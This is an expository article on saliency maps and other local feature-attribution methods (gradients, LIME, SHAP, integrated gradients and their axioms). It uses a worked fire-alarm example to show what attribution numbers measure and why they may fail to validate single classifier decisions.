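# Saliency maps and other local relevance attributions: what they measure and whether they can validate individual decisions

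## Classifiers, their scores and the first saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that shows how relevant each part of an image was to one automatic decision about that image. Red or bright areas usually stand for high relevance, and blue or dark areas for low. The same idea works for text, sensor recordings and tables, where the result is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input. The general name for such a list is an attribution map. Because each map concerns a single case, it appeals to people who have to act on single cases. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on classifying disturbances in electric power, calls explanations of this kind "essential for validating individual decisions" in safety-critical power systems. Whether a map can validate a decision depends on what its numbers measure, and understanding that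 requires knowing how the decision is made.

The decision comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as mail into spam and not spam, or chest X-rays into those with and without pneumonia. Developers train the classifier rather than writing the sorting rules themselves. They run a procedure over many examples with known labels that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The input also consists of numbers. Its components are called features, and a feature can be a pixel, a word, one sample of a voltage or one column of a patient's record. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total.

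Before making a decision, a classifier computes a score, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe as the amount of evidence for or against a class. A simple rule then turns the score into a decision. With two classes, the answer is often yes if the score is above a threshold and no otherwise. With many classes, the classifier computes a score for each and chooses the class with the highest score.

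Attribution methods analyze the score and do not take the threshold into account. If a hospital lowers its threshold for calling a scan suspicious, the decision on a particular patient can be reversed while the score, and any map computed from it, stays the same.

### The alarm model

An invented fire alarm is small enough to work through by hand. It has four features, all between 0 and 1. Three are smoke sensors, x1, x2 and x3, and the fourth, x4, is a reading of how hard the ventilation is running. The score is

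s = min(1, x1 + x2 + x3) − 0.5·x4

and the alarm sounds when s exceeds 0.4. The "min" is a cap: the three smoke readings add up, but the total never counts for more than 1. Ventilation pulls the score down, as it might in a kitchen where a running extractor fan usually means that somebody is frying onions.

Suppose all four readings are at their maximum, x = (1, 1, 1, 1). The smoke readings add up to 3, the cap reduces that to 1, and ventilation subtracts 0.5. The score is 0.5, and the alarm sounds.

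| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | sounds |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | sounds |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | sounds |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | silent |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | sounds |

The sensors are redundant, because any one of them at full strength has the same effect as all three together. It is therefore unclear which of them the alarm "relied on" when it sounded at (1, 1, 1, 1).

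One could answer none, since removing any single sensor leaves the score at 0.5. One could also answer all three equally, since they have the same reading and the same place in the formula, and without them the score would be −0.5. Sensor 1's reading is enough to reach the cap, so one could name it alone, but the same is true of sensors 2 and 3. Ventilation raises a different problem, because the alarm sounded despite it, but the score would have been twice as high without it.

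This is hard to settle because "relied on" has several exact meanings, which give different answers in a case like this one. More information about the model would not help, since the formula already describes it completely. A feature can, for example, make no difference near one input and a large difference elsewhere, so *Null importance* (2026) defines local and global irrelevance separately. An earlier version of the puzzle appears in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which describes a tiny network with two redundant inputs, both set to 1. Switching either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The paper uses this example to show that some popular methods underestimate features whose effect has already reached its maximum.

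### Why the weights do not give the reason

The alarm's four weights are 1, 1, 1 and −0.5. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is for the class. The alarm's cap makes it nonlinear, so reading its weights is not enough. Sensor 1 has a weight of 1, but removing it at (1, 1, 1, 1) doesn't change the alarm's output.

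A deep neural network has many bends of this sort. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The effect of a first-layer weight on the score depends on whether the later layers pass that effect on, which depends on the rest of the image. After training, the weights are also the same for every photograph, so a list of them cannot by itself explain why this photograph got the label "dog" and the next one got "flute". Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, call the parameters of deep models "abstract and disconnected from the real world".

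Most neurons, the units that make up a layer, do not stand for a single feature such as fur or metal. If they did, a list of the active ones would read almost like a reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, researchers can often re-describe the activity of many neurons as a mixture of cleaner patterns, some of which demonstrably influence what the model does. A list of such patterns still falls short of the reason for one decision.

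The first saliency maps came from a different approach, which holds the network fixed and uses the gradient to measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, the alarm's score in light smoke, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2), is 0.2. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, a rate of 1. Raising x4 by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.005, a rate of −0.5. The full gradient is (1, 1, 1, −0.5), which applies at that input and may differ at others.

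### The first maps

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in a journal in 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues argued that the usual tools ranked features for a whole dataset but could not explain individual decisions. They considered decision trees the only exception. They proposed using the gradient of the predicted class probability at the case in question as the explanation. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, a negative entry means that it would lower the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

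One test used handwritten digits, 16 by 16 pixels each, and a classifier trained to tell twos from eights. The classifier produced no probabilities, so the gradients came from a stand-in model, whose predictions differed from the classifier's on 2% of the test digits. For some of the twos, the explanation marked blank pixels where extra strokes would have completed an eight. That is a sensible answer to "why a two and not an eight?", but it would baffle a viewer who expects the map to highlight the ink.

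A larger trial concerned mutagenic chemicals, which damage DNA. The classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures, and Baehrens and colleagues computed explanations for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic in this way had positive gradients. The epoxide group makes most molecules mutagenic but not steroids, as toxicologists had discussed since 1983, and the gradient for that group was just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it. A single ranking of substructures for the whole dataset would not have shown this exception. The agreement with chemistry is impressive, but it concerns distributions over many compounds and doesn't establish how far to trust the explanation of any one molecule. Baehrens and colleagues also acknowledged that where the probability is flat, the gradient is zero and yields "no meaningful explanation".

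Work on images followed four years later. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus published *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, in which they covered parts of a picture and observed how the classifier's output changed. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They displayed the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel as an image, which they called a "class saliency map". Computing it took only one backward pass through the network. The term "saliency maps" had already appeared in the title of a 1995 conference paper by Mørch and others, which Samek and colleagues list among the early gradient methods. Vision scientists also use the term for maps of where human eyes go first.

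Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, so they used each map to draw a box around the object and entered the boxes in a public contest for locating objects in photographs. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set. The winner, which was trained on images with the boxes marked, failed on 29.9%. An error rate of 46.4% is respectable for a network trained only on labels, though a separate step that grouped pixels by colour contributed to the result. The result is decent evidence that pixels with large gradients tend to fall on the object, but not evidence about which property of the object raised the score.

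### What a reader sees

Such a map shows the photograph, or a faint copy of it, with some part highlighted. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how people read one, using a photograph from the class "tench", a freshwater fish. Viewers first look at the most prominent red region, in the middle of the picture, and then interpret it using what they know about the model, the data and the method. They supply most of the meaning themselves, because the map only marks a location.

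Viewers usually read a saliency map as some version of "the model was looking here". Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write of a detector "looking at the ski poles to predict skis". *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* presents heat maps to doctors as showing the areas that "the AI has concentrated on". This is harmless as shorthand, but Petsiuk and colleagues made their maps by hiding random parts of the image, typically 5,000 times, and recording how well the detection survived, which does not involve looking or concentrating.

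Even if a saliency map shows where a network is "looking", it does not show what the network is doing with that part of the image, as Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her example is a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Anyone shown only the husky map would take it for a good reason to classify the image as a husky. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes a related distinction between asking why the model chose a class and asking why it chose that class over another. The husky map alone does not help answer the second question.

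The saliency map also depends on the method used. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies three methods to a photograph of a dog behind a book, which a standard network had labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and a smoothed version of it highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network, highlighted only the area of the book. Readers may prefer the maps that highlight the dog because they know what a greyhound looks like, but that doesn't tell them what the network computed.

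People also read too much into the dark areas of a map, where importance is low. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) examines a small network that sorts fours from nines. For one misclassified digit, the map gave low importance to the horizontal cross-bar that distinguishes the two. The paper calls this a "smoking gun" showing that the network was "effectively ignoring" the cross-bar. That may be what happened, but a low number isn't enough to show it. In the alarm example, taking away any one of the three sensors changes nothing. By the paper's reasoning, the alarm ignored all three and so must have sounded without regard to smoke. But its score does depend on smoke, since it is −0.5 when there is none.

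## Local and global explanations

An attribution map is a local explanation because it concerns the model's output for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a population of inputs, such as all the scans a hospital takes in a year. Burkart and Huber distinguish the two by what the explaining procedure takes in. A local procedure takes the model and a single input with its prediction, while a global one takes the model and a data set. A local explanation can therefore change from one input to the next, whereas *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a global explanation as a single list of importance scores for all inputs.

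Local and global explanations can disagree about the same feature. Suppose the fire alarm from the previous section hangs in a smoky kitchen, and its log holds 1,000 readings, 999 of them with the ventilation off. The remaining reading is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1). The smoke sensors add up to 0.6 and ventilation subtracts 0.5, so the score is 0.1 and the alarm stays silent. If the ventilation input had been 0, the score would have been 0.6 and the alarm would have sounded. Averaged over the whole log, however, setting that input to 0 changes the score by only 0.0005. A global ranking would therefore put ventilation last, which is correct as a description of the log but doesn't explain why the alarm stayed silent on that one occasion.

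A local explanation has the opposite weakness, because one reading cannot show whether ventilation silences the alarm once in a thousand times or every evening. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) points out that a global explanation of a complicated model may drop subtleties that matter for validation, and that local explanations cannot validate the full model. Some findings can only be established across many cases. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise properties of three-dimensional shapes from long series of integers. One of their tools was permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across the data and measures how much performance drops. In some tasks the networks relied on a simpler quantity that merely correlates with the property, which explained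 why they generalised imperfectly. A map for one series could have raised that suspicion but could hardly have confirmed it.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines the distinction mathematically. A set of features is sufficient for an input if fixing those features at their current values determines the decision, whatever values the others take. A set is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible input. If the alarm's sensors read only 0 or 1, then at (1, 1, 1, 1) sensors 1, 2 and 3 are each sufficient alone, which gives three minimal local sets. The only minimal global set consists of all three smoke sensors. The paper proves that the minimal global set is always unique, whereas the number of minimal local sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

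They also prove that every feature is either redundant for all inputs or necessary for at least one, meaning that changing that feature alone can reverse the decision there. Sensor 1 is necessary at (1, 0, 0, 1) but not at (1, 1, 1, 1). Ventilation is redundant when the readings are all 0 or 1, since a single sensor at full strength sounds the alarm regardless of ventilation. Once partial readings such as 0.2 are allowed, ventilation can decide a case, as it did in the kitchen. A global explanation therefore depends on the population of inputs it covers, and "this feature never matters" means little unless those inputs are specified.

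### Two other meanings of "local"

Papers on attribution also use "local" and "global" in a different sense. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call an attribution local if it describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input. They call it global if it measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline input, such as all zeros. Their example is a formula for a person's capital after ten years, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so the second has the larger local attribution. But a person who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second, so the first has the larger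 global attribution relative to a baseline of zero.

The same reversal occurs with the silent alarm. Per unit of change, a smoke sensor has twice the effect of ventilation (1 versus 0.5). But compared with a baseline where the readings are zero, each sensor adds 0.2 and ventilation subtracts 0.5.

Both lists explain one input, so both are local in the usual sense. A reader could easily take "global attribution" in such a paper to describe the whole model. For this reason, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, find the terms misleading and write "baseline-oriented" instead of "global". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) keeps the usage of Ancona and colleagues, while *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls methods with a reference point "semi-local". The terms "sensitivity" and "contribution" are simpler.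 Sensitivity is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Contribution is the part of a score, or of a difference between two scores, that a method assigns to a feature.

Confusing sensitivity with contribution can lead to misjudging an attribution method. Iselborn and colleagues used a common test that removes features in order of relevance and records how the model's score changes. On linear models, the gradient did about as well as random numbers, even though it gives the sensitivities exactly. This is because removing a feature tests its contribution, which the gradient does not measure.

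The other meaning of "local" concerns the surroundings of an input. Burkart and Huber write that a local explanation is valid for the input and "its close vicinity". An explanation of one decision need not make this further claim. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define such an explanation precisely as a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the real one inside that region. The error is the share of inputs in the region on which the two classifiers disagree. Gradients fit this definition, with a small ball as the region and a linear classifier inside it. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

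If the region contains only the input itself, the explanation is trivially correct and worthless, and if it contains every input, the simple classifier could replace the model. Small regions are also hard to check, because an auditor who sees only decisions and explanations needs several data points within a region. When inputs have many features, the regions are often too small to contain that many.

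Whether a local explanation holds globally also depends on whether it has to match the model's decisions or its scores. In light smoke, the alarm's gradient corresponds to the formula x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.5·x4, without the cap. This formula makes the same decision as the alarm at every input, because once the smoke readings add up to 1, the alarm sounds with or without the cap. But it gives the wrong score whenever the smoke readings add up to more than 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1), it gives 2.5, while the true score is 0.5.

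Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that Shapley values, which SHAP computes, do not fit the form at all. SHAP, a widely used method, replaces features with values drawn from the population, in many combinations, and credits each feature with its average effect on the score. It therefore explains one input by comparing it with inputs that may be far away. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that equals 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x1 passes zero. On each side of the jump, SHAP and LIME give x1 the same relevance at any distance from it, although one might expect x1 to matter most near the jump. A variant of SHAP that draws its comparison values from nearby inputs gives x1 less relevance the further it is from the jump.

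Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object more strongly. Their example is a function that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, SHAP can still give relevance to features 3 and 4, which had no effect on that output. Amoukou and Brunel argue that this violates what a local attribution should do. A defender of SHAP could reply that features 3 and 4 would have mattered if feature 6 had been different, and that SHAP deliberately includes such cases. That is a fair reply, but few people looking at a map would guess that it includes them.

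### From one input to many

The weights of a linear model are a borderline case. The model's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same at every input, so using the gradient to explain one input describes the whole model. Burkart and Huber cite regression weights as a global explanation that needs no data. Multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives a local explanation, because the result changes with the input. The weights alone describe the model at every input but leave out the feature values, and a large weight on a feature that is almost always 0 rarely affects the output.

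Even for linear models, the global question can be harder than the local one. Bassan and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient set for one input is easy to find from the weights and the input's values. Checking whether a set is sufficient for every input is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. For neural networks and decision trees, however, they prove that the smallest global set is easier to find than the smallest local one.

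The most common way to get a global explanation from local ones is to average them. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), for example, computes a feature's global score as the mean of its absolute local scores. Taking absolute values discards the sign so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out. The resulting ranking is easy to read, but it hides exceptions such as the silent alarm.

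An average can also hide a feature that always matters. Suppose every entry in another log is either (1, 1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 0), because any real fire fills the room with smoke. Setting just one of the three smoke sensors to 0 never changes the score, so each has an average of 0. If an engineer discarded all three because of these averages, the alarm could no longer detect smoke.

SHAP would assign relevance to the sensors here because it also tests them in combination, but its averages can fail in other ways. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features on ring-shaped data. The output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0 at every data point. This can happen because SHAP mixes feature values from different data points and so evaluates the function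 outside the ring, where the function's outputs can mask the feature's effect.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values. They prove that a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at every point of this recombined population has no influence on the output there. Shuffling would also reveal the influence of the alarm's sensors, since it produces readings such as (1, 0, 0, 0), where changing sensor 1 would change the output. Averaging over the shuffled data is a safer way to decide which features to discard, but the average partly describes inputs that never occur.

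*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) notes that researchers also cluster local maps. Clustering keeps several patterns that averaging would merge into one, and it has exposed some shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. A description of a cluster, or of any other subgroup, is a global explanation of a smaller population. The exception for steroids in the 2009 trial on mutagenic chemicals was a subgroup finding of this kind.

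Amoukou and Brunel use clusters to explain single inputs. For each data point, they measure how much worse the prediction becomes when a new model is trained without a given feature. They then cluster the points by these measurements and use each cluster's average to explain its members. In a longer kitchen log, the readings with the ventilation on might form their own cluster instead of being averaged with all the others. Group averages are also more stable than single explanations, and statisticians know how to calculate error margins for them. However, two inputs in one cluster get the same explanation even if they differ in a way that matters. Because the models without the feature are newly trained, the result also partly reflects what any model could predict from the data.

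A map for a concept inside the network combines the two levels differently. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) start with many images that do or do not contain, say, a wheel, and find a direction in one layer's activity that separates the two groups. For a single image, they then trace the relevance for a detected object back from the output to that layer, keep only the part that lies along the wheel direction, and trace that part back to the pixels. The resulting map is local because it explains one output, but the meaning of "wheel" comes from the whole set of images. The map links the relevant pixels to a concept as well as showing where they are. However, the relevance values no longer add up as they do in the original method, and the map is only as good as the direction, which requires that the layer encode the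 concept linearly.

### Other ways to explain the same decision

Attribution is one of several kinds of local explanation. For the silent alarm at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1), an attribution map measured against readings of zero is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.5). A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the alarm would have sounded if the ventilation reading had been below 0.4. Unlike the map, this explanation depends on the alarm's threshold. There is usually more than one such change, and here a reading above 0.5 on sensor 1 would also have set off the alarm.

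An example-based explanation points to a similar past case. This might be a reading of (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9) from another kitchen, where somebody was frying onions and the alarm also stayed silent. People find such comparisons easy to grasp, but they depend on what counts as similar. If the smoke readings were the same but ventilation were at 0.3, the alarm would have sounded. ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Motzkus and colleagues describe, builds the comparison into the model by matching features of a new image to prototypes of each class.

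A rule states conditions under which the decision stays the same. For the alarm, one rule is that it stays silent whenever no smoke sensor reads above 0.2 and ventilation reads at least 0.4. The method Anchors searches for such rules, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat them as a box around the input in which the decision is mostly constant. Because a rule also covers other inputs, anyone with access to the model can test it on them. Rules can also be aggregated. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) combines Anchors explanations from a collection of documents into a list of the ten most important terms for a spam detector. The naive way to do this repeats a computationally intensive search for every word of every document.

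## The relevance attribution operator

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls the rule that produces an attribution map a relevance attribution operator and writes it as

τ_x(θ) = R_θ(x)

Here x is the input, a recording of a voltage at N moments. θ (theta) stands for the classifier's weights, and f_θ is the classifier with those weights. The operator is τ (tau), and its subscript x means that the input stays fixed while the weights may vary. The result, R_θ(x), is a list of N relevance values, where R_θ(x)[n] is the value for sample n. For the fire alarm, N is 4, x is the four readings, and θ holds the weights 1, 1, 1 and −0.5.

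Both θ and x appear in the result because a map describes a model and an input together. Suppose an engineer changes the alarm's ventilation weight from −0.5 to −0.3. At (1, 1, 1, 1), ventilation now lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 0.5, so its relevance changes although the readings are the same. A hospital that updates its classifier would also need new maps for its old scans. The outlines that a program traces in a photograph don't depend on θ, so they cannot explain the classifier's decision, even if they look like a saliency map.

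The paper describes R_θ(x)[n] as the influence of sample n on the decision, but the formula doesn't define influence. A rule that returns zero for every feature would also fit it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) says that its own, similar definition admits many methods that do not track importance at all. Getting a meaningful number requires several choices that the notation does not show.

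### Choices that the notation hides

One choice is which class to explain, because each class has its own score and therefore its own map. In the paper on power disturbances, the user can name a class or use the predicted one, but the maps in the experiments are for the true class. The networks misclassified about 2% of the test recordings, and for those the map explains a class that the network did not predict. A control-room operator doesn't know the true class and would have to use the map for the predicted one.

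The kind of output matters as well. Most neural networks first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. Suppose the alarm's maker converts its score s into a probability of fire, 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.4))), which is 0.5 at the threshold. The effect of setting ventilation to 0 then depends on which output one looks at:

| Input | Change in score | Change in probability | Change in decision |
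|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.73 to 1.00 | none |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1) | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.99 | silent to sounding |

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the question of which output to explain for logit models, which produce log-odds, a probability and an accept-or-reject decision. Researchers have not settled on one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use an output between 0 and 1 in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A map can also explain the difference between two classes' scores. If fur raises the scores for "husky" and "wolf" equally, it is relevant to each score but not to the difference.

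Contributions also depend on the reference input. At (1, 1, 1, 1), ventilation contributes −0.5 against a reference of all zeros. It contributes nothing against a smoke-free kitchen with the fan running, (0, 0, 0, 1), because the ventilation reading is the same in the input and the reference. For images, a common reference is a black picture, and some methods then automatically give black pixels zero relevance. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is a problem when the image shows a blackbird.

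Many methods estimate what the score would be if some features were absent, but a classifier needs a value for every feature, so the missing values must be filled in. Suppose half the entries in the alarm's log are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and the other half are all zeros. For the input (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0), the score with only sensor 1 present depends on how the other readings are filled in. Setting them to zero gives 0.3. Drawing them from the whole log gives 0.9 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Drawing them only from entries in which sensor 1 also reads 0.3 gives 0.9.

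*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill the gaps left by removed features. All eight used the same approximation procedure, so that differences in software would not distort the comparison. No version was best on every measure. Filling with zeros did best on a test that deletes features in order of relevance, but its rankings did not agree with those of the versions that draw values from data.

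How inputs are grouped into features can completely change their relevance. At (1, 1, 1, 1), a method that sets one reading at a time to zero gives each of the three smoke sensors a relevance of 0. Treating the three sensors as one feature gives that feature a relevance of 1 with the same method. The same choice arises in images, between pixels and patches, and in tables, between single columns and groups of related ones. In the power study, one method covered 60 samples at a time while another grouped them in blocks of 16, so their maps had different resolutions.

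Some operators also use random numbers. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run can return a different map for the same model and input. The formal definition includes the random draw as ξ (xi), giving τ_x(θ, ξ). For example, one could explain the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1) by starting from zeros, switching the readings on in random order and crediting each with the resulting change in score. Whichever smoke sensor comes first gets 1, and the other two get 0. Over all possible orders, each averages 1/3. After 100 random orders, a sensor's average is still typically off from 1/3 by about 0.05.

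The last step is to turn the numbers into a picture. Averaging over all orders gives the alarm the map (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2). The paper on power disturbances takes absolute values and, for display, stretches each map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. For the alarm, this produces (0, 0, 0, 1), which shows smoke as having no relevance. Stretching the signed values instead produces (1, 1, 1, 0), which shows ventilation as having none. The signs can carry information. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive and negative values differently on a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina. The edges of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

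### When the model writes text

A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The input is the text so far, every possible next token is a class, and the score is the logit or probability of one of those tokens. A feature is usually one input token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient-based methods compute a value for each number in the embedding, then add up those values to get one value per token.

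An answer of 200 tokens involves 200 such decisions, each with its own map. The tokens the model has written become part of the input, so the map for a late word may highlight the words just before it and assign little relevance to the user's question.

Sundararajan and colleagues computed one map per output token for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. The map for "und" mostly marked "and", and the map for "morgen" mostly marked "morning". These maps are easy to check because most words in the two sentences correspond. It is harder to say what a good map would look like for a model that summarises a contract.

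Absent words need a replacement too. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains models that process financial language, takes the replacements from a baseline text. In "demand was strong", the relevance of "strong" might be large if the baseline has "weak" in its place and close to zero if it has "robust". Sarpong and Commey add that one could explain the probability or correctness of a whole answer instead of a single token. They also list sentences, retrieved documents and the developer's standing instructions as possible features, and call attribution for large language models largely an open problem.

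### Properties of a good operator

Since the definition admits almost anything, researchers compare operators by properties that a sensible one should have. They call these properties axioms.

Completeness requires the relevance values to add up to the input's score minus the reference's score. At (1, 1, 1, 1), with a reference of zeros, that difference is 0.5, and the map (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2) meets the requirement. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives the map (0, 0, 0, −1/2), which adds up to −0.5 and so does not. Under completeness, a relevance of 0.2 means 0.2 points of score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this useful when the score itself matters, for example when a model sets an insurance premium.

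Under linearity, if a developer averages the scores of two classifiers, the map for the average score must equal the average of the two maps. Taking absolute values violates this. If a feature contributes 0.3 in one model and −0.3 in the other, its average contribution is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.3. According to the paper on power disturbances, the average of several networks' LIME or Grad-CAM maps generally differs from the map of their average prediction.

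A feature that the model never uses should get zero relevance. This rules out some ways of filling in absent features. Suppose an installer adds a backup sensor that always agrees with sensor 1 but isn't wired into the alarm's formula. In the log described above, where half the entries show light smoke, any one of the four sensors is enough to tell whether there is smoke. If we fill in absent values only from log entries that match the known values, the Shapley value gives all four sensors a relevance of about 0.11, including the unconnected one. Sarpong and Commey say that exact Shapley values always give unused features zero relevance, but that isn't true when absent values are filled in this way.

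Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that both return the amount by which x1 exceeds x2 + 1, or zero if it doesn't. One subtracts 1 after processing x1, and the other subtracts it before. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both return 1. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed for saturated features, gives the inputs relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. An engineer studying a network's internal steps might want to see such differences, but they would mislead someone asking how the inputs affect the score, because that relationship is the same in both networks.

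### Whether axioms can single out one method

Some researchers hope that a set of reasonable axioms leaves only one possible attribution method. Lloyd Shapley proved such a result in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. He showed that only one way of dividing them satisfies completeness and linearity, gives nothing to members who contribute nothing, and gives equal shares to interchangeable members (symmetry).

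Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also works for the alarm's smoke sensors. At full smoke, any group of one or more sensors brings the smoke total to 1. This rule is a combination of all-or-nothing games, each of which has value 1 if every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. It equals the sum of the games for the three single sensors, minus those for the three pairs, plus the one for all three together. In each game, the axioms require the members to share the value equally and the other sensors to get nothing. By linearity, sensor 1 must therefore get 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

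Results like this have persuaded many users. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the only attribution method with these four properties, and *Shapley in Context* cites the axioms as its reason for choosing a version of it. Sundararajan and colleagues also had a practical reason for turning to axioms, because every experimental test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model or from side effects of altering the data.

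However, uniqueness can be claimed for more than one method. Sundararajan and colleagues favoured integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. They acknowledged that the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms and that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". For the alarm at (1, 0.5, 0, 0), with a reference of all zeros, integrated gradients gives the two active sensors 0.67 and 0.33, while the Shapley value gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Both pairs add up to the score of 1.

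The original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients and its relatives was also wrong. Lundstrom and colleagues traced the error to a cost-sharing theorem borrowed from economics. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the cost, but a network's score can fall as a feature increases. They found that attributions computed along a route that doubles back between reference and input also satisfy the stated axioms, but can give negative relevance to a feature that never lowers the score. An additional axiom excludes such routes.

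Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later established four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set includes proportionality, which requires shares measured against zero to be proportional to the inputs when the score depends only on their sum, as the alarm's does on its smoke readings. This favours shares of 0.67 and 0.33 in the example above. The mathematics is sound, but someone who wants a sensor's average effect over all orders of arrival has no reason to accept this axiom, so the disagreement is now about which axioms to choose.

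Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and zero relevance for unused features force a map to stay close to the gradient multiplied by the change from the reference. The permitted deviation depends on how strongly the model curves, so the theorem only weakly constrains maps for networks with sharp bends, where methods disagree most. Their own approach keeps only linearity. They define relevance for very simple functions and extend the definition to more complex ones, so the result depends on the definition chosen for the simple functions.

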